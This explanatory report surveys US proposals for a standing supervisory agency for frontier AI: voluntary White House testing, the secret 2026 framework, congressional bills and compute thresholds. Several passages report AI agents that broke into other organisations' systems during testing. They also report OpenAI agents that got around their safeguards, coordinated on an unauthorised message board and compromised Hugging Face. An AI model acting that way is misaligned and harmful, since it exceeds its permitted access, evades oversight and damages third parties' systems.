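# Proposals for a standing supervisory agency for frontier AI developers

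## What standing supervision of frontier AI means and what exists today

A standing supervisory agency for frontier AI would be a public body that continuously oversees the few companies building the most capable AI models, not only after one of them has caused harm. Senators, scholars, campaign groups and some AI companies have proposed versions of it since 2023. As of December 2026, the United States has no such agency. Instead, the White House runs voluntary arrangements that have come to resemble official approval in some respects.

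A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, meaning that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on the web. Bills usually define frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them, which is the process in which a model learns from data. There are few frontier developers because entry costs so much. A developer needs huge numbers of specialised chips, data centres and electricity to run them, and researchers whom a handful of employers compete to hire, and it pays for most of this before the model earns anything. When the White House sought safety pledges from the industry in September 2026, six companies signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A worldwide list would add several Chinese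 developers and still be short. This makes the proposals more practical, since an agency that watches a dozen companies can get to know each of them well.

### Rules, enforcement and supervision

"Regulating AI" can mean making rules, enforcing them or supervising companies. Officials make a rule when they decide, say, that every developer must test whether its models would help someone build a biological weapon. They enforce it when they suspect that a company has broken it, by investigating, alleging a violation and seeking a penalty. Supervision doesn't require suspicion: at the largest US banks, for example, examiners work on the premises throughout the year, read internal records, question managers and press them to fix a weakness before it causes a loss. A standing supervisor for frontier AI would have a similar right to inspect named companies, question them and act at any time.

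California has adopted some parts of standing supervision. Its SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks (their written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks) and to report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can sue a company that fails to do either. But the act doesn't give any state official a general right to inspect a developer's models.

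Registration, licensing and inspection are separate supervisory powers, and an English café that sells wine is subject to all three. The owner must register the business with the local council before opening, and the council cannot refuse. To sell wine, the owner needs a licence, which the council can withhold. A food-safety officer may also inspect the kitchen unannounced, even if no customer has complained. With registration for AI, an agency would know who is training a large model. With licensing, the developer would need approval before training or releasing it. Inspection would let officials check for themselves what the model can do and how the company guards it. Congress could grant any of these powers alone, but an agency that licensed without inspecting would have to rely on the developer's own paperwork.

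### The case for a supervisor, and the alternatives

The main argument for standing supervision starts from the government's lack of information. A developer can run a model internally for months before any outsider sees it, and only the developer holds the training records, test results and incident records. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments (ARI 2026). These groups campaign for regulation, but the government's conduct gives their claim some support. When the Commerce Department moved against two Anthropic models in June 2026, it apparently acted on a tip from another company, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity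 Policy* (2026).

Models also change faster than rules. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon (TrustList, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026), while a federal agency often needs a year or more to adopt a regulation. Officials with a general right to ask questions can change what they ask without waiting for a new law.

Some harms are also irreversible. A developer cannot recall a model once strangers have downloaded it, and a fine cannot help people killed by an engineered disease. Harm can also happen before a product launches, so a rule that applies only from the day of sale would not cover all of it. Gao (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that, shortly before August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers during testing.

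People who think the worst outcomes are unlikely will find this argument less persuasive and a permanent inspectorate hard to justify. The knowledge gap also makes a supervisor hard to staff, because it needs people who can follow what the developers are doing. A new agency would have to compete for them with the companies it supervises. The Brennan Center points out that the Trump administration has cut a third of the staff of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

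Liability is the oldest alternative. The law lets the developer, which knows the most about its model, choose the precautions and makes it pay if they fail, so the state need not guess which test matters. But victims must prove that the model caused their loss, and payment may come years later. The threat of damages also deters less once the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns, a problem that is worst for the disasters a supervisor is supposed to prevent.

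SB 53 relies on published disclosures, which cost the state little and let researchers, journalists and investors compare what a company promised with what it did. Their weakness is that the company writes them. ARI and its co-signers expect transparency to keep falling short unless Congress adds binding standards. California is now the main test, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that how it carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

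Others would regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. Hospitals, banks and employers already have regulators who know their fields, and most everyday harm from AI happens in settings like these. Gao reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have opposed early restrictions on models, arguing that freely downloadable models widen competition and help defenders. Google's Kent Walker has proposed combining updated versions of existing laws, for problems such as child safety and copyright, with an independent body under federal oversight that would verify voluntary safety audits of frontier models. Rules on use work less well against criminals who ignore them, or against an AI agent that escapes during testing, before it has any users.

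These tools can also be used alongside a supervisor. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would combine government evaluators inside companies with liability for what the companies' models do unprompted, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Voluntary testing and the order of 2 June 2026

Under an order President Biden signed in 2023, the Commerce Department was to collect the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its dangerous abilities. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) still tests models that developers choose to share, but it cannot require them to provide one. In May 2026, the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind,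 Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described as a sharp change of course.

The administration changed its mind largely because of one model, Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic warned in spring 2026 that Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software, a skill as useful to attackers as to defenders. Some officials began to talk of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A draft order gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump shelved it over fears that it would hurt innovation, and David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, reportedly dropped his opposition once the review period was cut to 30 days, the Brennan Center notes.

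Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June. Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up, with other agencies, a classified set of tests of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA uses the tests to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

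The order's 30-day period comes before the model reaches even selected outside customers, though press accounts often describe it as a review before public release. The order is narrower than the general case for supervision because a model is "covered" only on the basis of its cyber abilities. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Just Security reports that a week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for mandatory third-party testing on biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as well as cybersecurity.

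Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing new models. This stops officials from using section 3 as their authority for a licence, but it does not affect their powers under other laws or bind Congress. It is therefore narrower than Tech Policy Press suggests in reading it as explicitly forbidding an FDA for AI. A company that felt pushed into asking permission also could not sue under the order, because section 5(c) creates no right enforceable against the government. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export-control law, not the order, to cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

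CAISI meanwhile became somewhat less visible. The order mentions the Commerce Department only as a body to consult, and officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carry out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete, in a statement quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with representatives of more than ten companies. They planned to share details only with participating companies and not to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework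 for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records. In late October the government answered that all 30 documents it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from release. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government's index of the documents lists a seven-page file named "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July. The group had also asked for records identifying the legal authority for the framework, and got none.

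People at the August meeting have disclosed some of the framework's content. Gao reports that it applies only to closed models, which a developer keeps on its own servers. Advisers told the companies that, for now, the government would not put open-weight models through the voluntary tests. Anyone can download and alter these models, and a developer cannot withdraw them after release. The threshold for coverage is secret. At the time of the meeting, the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work together, with no single official in charge.

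### What the White House asks before a release

Under the order, the government therefore asks a developer with a powerful closed model to bring it to officials before launch, let the NSA determine whether it is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and agree with officials on who gets it first. Several cases since June suggest that the White House asks for more than this.

In late June, before the framework existed, OpenAI complied with the administration's request to restrict its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved. In the same statement, the company objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. In July CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had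 taken over choosing early users, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously done through their own programmes. Judging by The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, companies that want a place on the list have had trouble learning how it works. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British government testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The process was still running in late October, when Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to a small group of cyber defenders and said it was taking part in the government's voluntary testing.

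A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. That is legally correct, because no statute requires a developer to wait. If the 30 days run out with the tests unfinished or the two sides still in disagreement, the developer can apparently release the model anyway. The Brennan Center doubts that many would risk it. The administration had already shown that it could act against a company that displeased it, through the June export directive and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in February. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the result a system of "soft compliance" and told Gao that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model.

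For this reason, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system, and Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff's bill to require approval before release, would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The comparison is fair about who has more power in the weeks before a launch, but it understates how much a statute would change. Today's practice rests on requests, a secret document and companies' fear of the government's other powers, and it covers only closed models with strong cyber skills. Companies cannot check a decision against a published standard, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat rivals alike. Five Democratic senators complained about this before the August meeting and asked the White House to disclose its criteria and replace its shifting instructions with public rules.

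The administration has since added pledges, and in December its AI task force gave the six signatories of the September accord dates for steps such as hiring outside auditors, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. These measures are also voluntary. A president can request, persuade and use existing legal powers, but the Brennan Center observes that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them.

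## Who has proposed an agency, from 2023 to December 2026

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress to create an agency to license AI developers. Members of both parties have since drafted proposals for one, but none has become law. The table lists the proposals in Congress and the stage each had reached by early December 2026.

| Date | Proposal | Sponsors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
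| September 2023 | Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act | Sens. Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) | One-page outline, never a bill |
| April 2024 | Framework on extreme AI risks | Sens. Romney (R), Reed (D), Moran (R), King (I) | Led to the December 2024 bill |
| December 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S.5616 | The same four and Sen. Hassan (D) | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S.2938 | Sens. Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Introduced, not passed |
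| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Reps. Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin (R); Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam (D) | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | The same six | Introduced, not passed |
| September 2026 | Senate leaders' negotiations | Sens. Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | No text public by mid-September |
| September 2026 | Separate Senate bill | Sen. Sanders (I) | Not passed |
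| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Rep. Trahan (D) | Under negotiation with Obernolte |
| December 2026 | SAFE AI Act | Reps. Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Discussion draft |
| December 2026 | MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D) | Introduced |

### The first proposals, 2023 and 2024

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He suggested an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred to have existing agencies regulate particular uses of AI.

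The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, were receptive, partly because they thought Congress had acted too late on social media. In September they published a framework calling for an independent oversight body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. They held a hearing on it but didn't turn it into a bill.

In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed a narrower framework that covered only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. It listed several options for the oversight body without choosing one. The same month, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a complete model bill. The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration to issue permits for the riskiest systems, but no member of Congress introduced it.

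In May 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research but did not propose a new regulator.

Romney's group introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act on 19 December 2024. The bill (text on GovInfo) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing. It had no real chance of a vote because that Congress ended two weeks later, when Romney also retired.

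### The turn against regulation in 2025

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and rescinded Biden's order on AI testing. That month DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that came close to the best American ones, which strengthened the argument that regulation would make the United States lose its lead. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Altman, who had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate two years earlier, told it in May that requiring official approval before a release would be disastrous for the American lead.

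Opponents of regulation also tried to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them. The ban would have preempted these laws, meaning that federal law would override them, without setting federal rules in their place. Few members of Congress wanted a federal regulator in 2025, but almost no senator was willing to leave AI without any regulator, and the Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

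The states went ahead. California enacted SB 53 in September, and New York followed in December with a similar law, the RAISE Act.

Hawley and Blumenthal were the main exception in Congress. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the act would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and require developers of the most powerful systems to take part before releasing them. A year later, Congress had still not voted on the bill.

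The administration kept trying to stop states from regulating AI. On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered White House officials to recommend a federal law that would override state laws conflicting with his AI policy (Mitchell 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). Supporters of federal oversight now had something to bargain with, because the White House and much of the industry wanted preemption and needed Democratic votes in the Senate to get it.

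### The June 2026 draft and the three-year freeze

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that preempted state AI laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, he eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to act. Mythos also changed minds in the White House.

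OpenAI and Anthropic each published a blueprint for federal regulation in June. On 4 June, two days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, a text that members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Many of its 269 pages were about jobs and education, but its main provisions would have written CAISI into law and put it in charge of a system of safety frameworks, incident reports and private evaluators.

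In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. They could still have regulated how people deploy and use AI, and the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists other laws that would have survived, including those on civil rights, copyright and product liability. According to the same document, the draft would "preempt" California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law on watermarking AI-generated media. It would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, the equivalent law in Illinois, by making their main requirements national and letting state attorneys general help enforce them. The draft itself made no such distinction, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* pointed out. States could no longer have strengthened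 their "federalized" laws.

Obernolte and Trahan's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) presents a single national standard as the way to protect the public without holding back innovation. Their concern about a patchwork of state laws is more convincing for small companies than for frontier developers. AB 2013 has no size threshold, so a start-up has to comply with it just as Google does. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 apply to a handful of very rich companies and have broadly similar requirements, so a developer that has written a safety framework for California has done much of the work for New York.

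Objections came quickly. Brad Carson, the president of ARI and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal law a ceiling on state laws instead of a floor, Roll Call reported. ARI had already started advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another campaign group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it gave too little protection to justify overriding the states. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, generally supported the effort but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime".

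Some conservatives were also unhappy. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House wanted preemption but had been sceptical of any bill with strict requirements for companies. Its support for the whole bargain was therefore uncertain.

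Trahan's office defended the three-year limit as a way to make Congress return to the subject. But Roll Call reported that CAISI's authority would also have ended three years after enactment. If Congress had not acted by then, the states would have regained their powers at the same time as CAISI lost its supervisory authority.

### The FRONTIER Act and the summer's incidents

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the same six members introduced the part of the draft on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925. The new version moved oversight from CAISI to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and added a power to suspend dangerous models.

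The bill was introduced in the same week as news of a serious incident. OpenAI agents had got around their safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to the Office of Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the bill's six sponsors, said in the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that an incident like this "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

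The incident probably gave the sponsors a vivid argument for a bill they had nearly finished, rather than prompting them to write it. They had been revising the June draft for seven weeks, and the copy of the bill from the Office of Lori Trahan (2026) is timestamped 22 July.

The sponsors had also narrowed the preemption clause. The June draft covered every state law aimed specifically at model development, while the FRONTIER Act covered only transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. A law such as AB 2013 would apparently not have been preempted. But the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause was aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and the summary mentions no end date. The change was therefore smaller for frontier developers than it looked, since these were the state laws that applied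 to them most directly.

Many safety advocates nevertheless came to support the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he thought passing it would be hard. His comment appears in the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements chosen to promote the bill, but several of the supporters quoted there also had reservations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI companies, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. This was a practical concern because the bill gave the new under secretary 180 days to write the main rules, and agencies often miss such deadlines. ARI, which had fought the June draft, was less critical of this bill, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical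 Changes* (2026) indicates.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and co-founders, signed a statement asking the government to support an international effort on ways to pace automated AI development. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representative Whitesides's office says was written in response, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves.

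### September in the Senate

In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their products could threaten human existence. A few days later Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had failed on social media and must not fail again. Blumenthal had made much the same comparison in 2023, but Schiff could also cite developers that had since lost control of their own agents.

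Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were already negotiating a bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, thought it might appear within a week. According to Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, it would have made developers legally responsible for designing their products to avoid catastrophe, let the government block some unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

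Cruz's part in this was a change from 2025, when he championed the ten-year ban on state AI laws. But he had cancelled a committee session on AI due before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

Hawley and Blumenthal responded by asking for a vote on their 2025 bill. In a letter quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they wrote that the hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any remaining doubt about the danger. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, proposed a separate bill that month.

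Twenty organisations and five individuals signed ARI's coalition letter to the Senate, dated 16 September. Besides ARI, the signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. They called the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts evidence of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", and made three minimum demands for any federal law. They wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards, and independent evaluators to examine models before developers use them internally as well as before release. They also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, so that Congress did not replace strong state laws with weaker national ones.

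The letter in ARI's files doesn't explicitly ask for a new agency, but someone in government would have to write and enforce the standards. Its individual signatories included Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, which the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause was meant to displace. The advocacy group Public Knowledge also signed, though it has endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases.

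Nothing reached a vote before the elections. Solender reported that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned against smothering innovation and signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ended after polling day. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. In December, Hashim and colleagues' list of serious options included neither a bill from the Senate talks nor Sanders's bill.

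### Anthropic's draft and the midterm elections

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would rely on independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, let the government block a model only in narrowly defined emergencies, and preempt some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it contained the same "sensible policies" as its June blueprint.

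A bill like Anthropic's might have seemed ambitious in June, but by October it drew wide criticism from safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent. He also worried that if Congress passed a weak law while it was ready to act, it might not return to the subject for years. Anthropic could fairly answer that it had taken the same position since June, but lawmakers' expectations had risen in the meantime.

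Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. It's hard to say how much AI contributed to the result. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups favouring safety rules did well. Politicians who had feared the industry's money had less reason to afterwards. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had already asked the party's leaders to set up a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won back the House, according to Solender.

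### Three bills that leave state laws standing

On 19 November, about two weeks after the elections, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act the same day, with the full text to follow. The text of the SAFE AI Act came out as a discussion draft on 2 December, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

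Hashim and colleagues write that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone other than the developer evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ mainly in how far they go. The MONITOR Act would require approval, the SAFE AI Act would set binding safety standards, and the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal standards. Trahan's bill therefore still doesn't meet the first demand in the coalition's September letter.

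None of the three overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". In six months the leading proposals had gone from a three-year freeze on state regulation of model development, to a narrower ban, to no ban on stronger laws. The election probably helped, since Democrats no longer had to accept preemption to get a hearing for their bills in the House, but it wasn't the only reason. The coalition had asked for a federal floor in September. In the Office of Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy, a Republican, praised the SAFE AI Act for leaving room for "Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. Like Roy's objection in June, this was a states' rights argument that many conservatives already accepted.

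Dropping preemption, however, removes the main thing that the bills offered to the White House, much of the industry and Republicans such as Obernolte. The July bill had three Republican sponsors, while Maloy is the only Republican on any of the December bills. Trahan says talks with Obernolte are continuing, but he has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump would still have to sign any bill or Congress would have to override his veto.

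Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a month after Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Its supporters will then have to reintroduce it, along with any of the other bills they want to keep.

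## Which companies and models would be supervised

A bill to create a supervisor for frontier AI must specify which companies the agency would cover. It could set the threshold by the computing used to build a model, the model's capabilities, or the company's size. The choice matters most for unusual companies, such as a rich developer with a very efficient model or a new developer with almost no revenue.

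The usual test for which models to supervise has been the amount of computing used to train them, because officials can apply it before a model exists. Several bills set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). A chip that completes 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 8,000 years to reach that threshold, so a developer would need about 25,000 such chips to reach it in four months. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this test suited regulators while bigger training runs were the main source of new abilities, because officials could track who was buying the chips and electricity and roughly predict how capable the next model would be.

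### The figures in two proposals

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company of any size becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train such a model. Two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending, totalled over the previous 36 months and across affiliated companies. Scott Franklin, one of the Republican sponsors, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", Ripon Advance reported.

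In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) recommended a computing threshold ten times lower, but would cover only companies that also meet an annual revenue or spending requirement.

| Test | Training computing | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Over 10²⁶ operations | Any |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Over 10²⁶ | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
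| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending, per year |

According to the Office of Lori Trahan, each tier of the FRONTIER Act adds new duties to those of the tier below, and only developers in the top tier would have to hire a licensed private evaluator. The revised bill could set different figures.

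Two hypothetical developers show how the tests differ. Developer A had $8 billion in revenue last year, spent $12 billion on AI research and trained its best model with 6×10²⁵ operations. Developer B is a year old. It has trained a model with 2×10²⁶ operations and spent $1.5 billion on research, but it has had only $30 million in revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, A isn't a frontier developer, although it has enough revenue and spending for the top tier. B is a frontier developer, but its low revenue keeps it in the bottom tier. Anthropic's test covers both, because each used more than 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $1 billion in a year.

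If A's next model took 1.7 times as much computing, A would go from having no duties under the FRONTIER Act to having all of them. Anthropic's test can also be narrower than the Act's. If B had spread its $1.5 billion evenly over three years, the Act would still have covered it, but Anthropic's test would not have, because B would have spent only $500 million a year.

### Most Claude models are below the threshold

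Developer A has real counterparts. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes internal data on how the company's models have improved. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported, citing Kaplan, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a clarification relayed on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Those models would therefore fall below the FRONTIER Act's threshold even by the Act's broad way of counting.

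Anthropic would probably still be a frontier developer, because a developer needs only one large model to qualify. Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. But many of the Act's duties apply to individual models. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines a critical safety incident as, among other things, a loss of control of a frontier model. If Anthropic lost control of a smaller Claude model, it would apparently not have to report the incident under that part of the definition.

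California's SB 53 did not cover the summer's OpenAI hack, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blames the law's training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures, so his explanation may be partly guesswork.

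Developers expected training runs to keep growing. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, March 2025). If models had grown that way across the whole range, 10²⁶ would now be a low threshold. Instead, much of the improvement came from better methods. McCandlish expects methods to improve faster as AI does more of the research, even if training runs grow little.

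A threshold based on training ignores the computing a model uses to work on an answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) described this problem in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their example was OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that performs better when it has more computing time to answer. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They also found no research showing that models become especially dangerous at 10²⁶, which legislators had chosen as a rough way to catch the generation after GPT-4.

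Deciding which computing to count toward the threshold is also difficult. Developers often use one model to write training data for another, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the computing behind that data should count. They ask the same about a training run that fails and restarts, and about a model that keeps learning after release. If a model above the threshold produces a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a powerful model below the threshold, legislators would have to decide whether to cover the second model. Regulators could answer all these questions, but companies would have reason to arrange their accounts of computing to suit the answers, and states might answer differently.

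The consequences of a badly placed threshold depend on what a covered developer has to do. Under a licensing bill such as the MONITOR Act, a dangerous model just below the threshold would get no review.

### Lowering the threshold

In the statement reported by IT之家, McCandlish said Anthropic regarded 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10²⁵ since June. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

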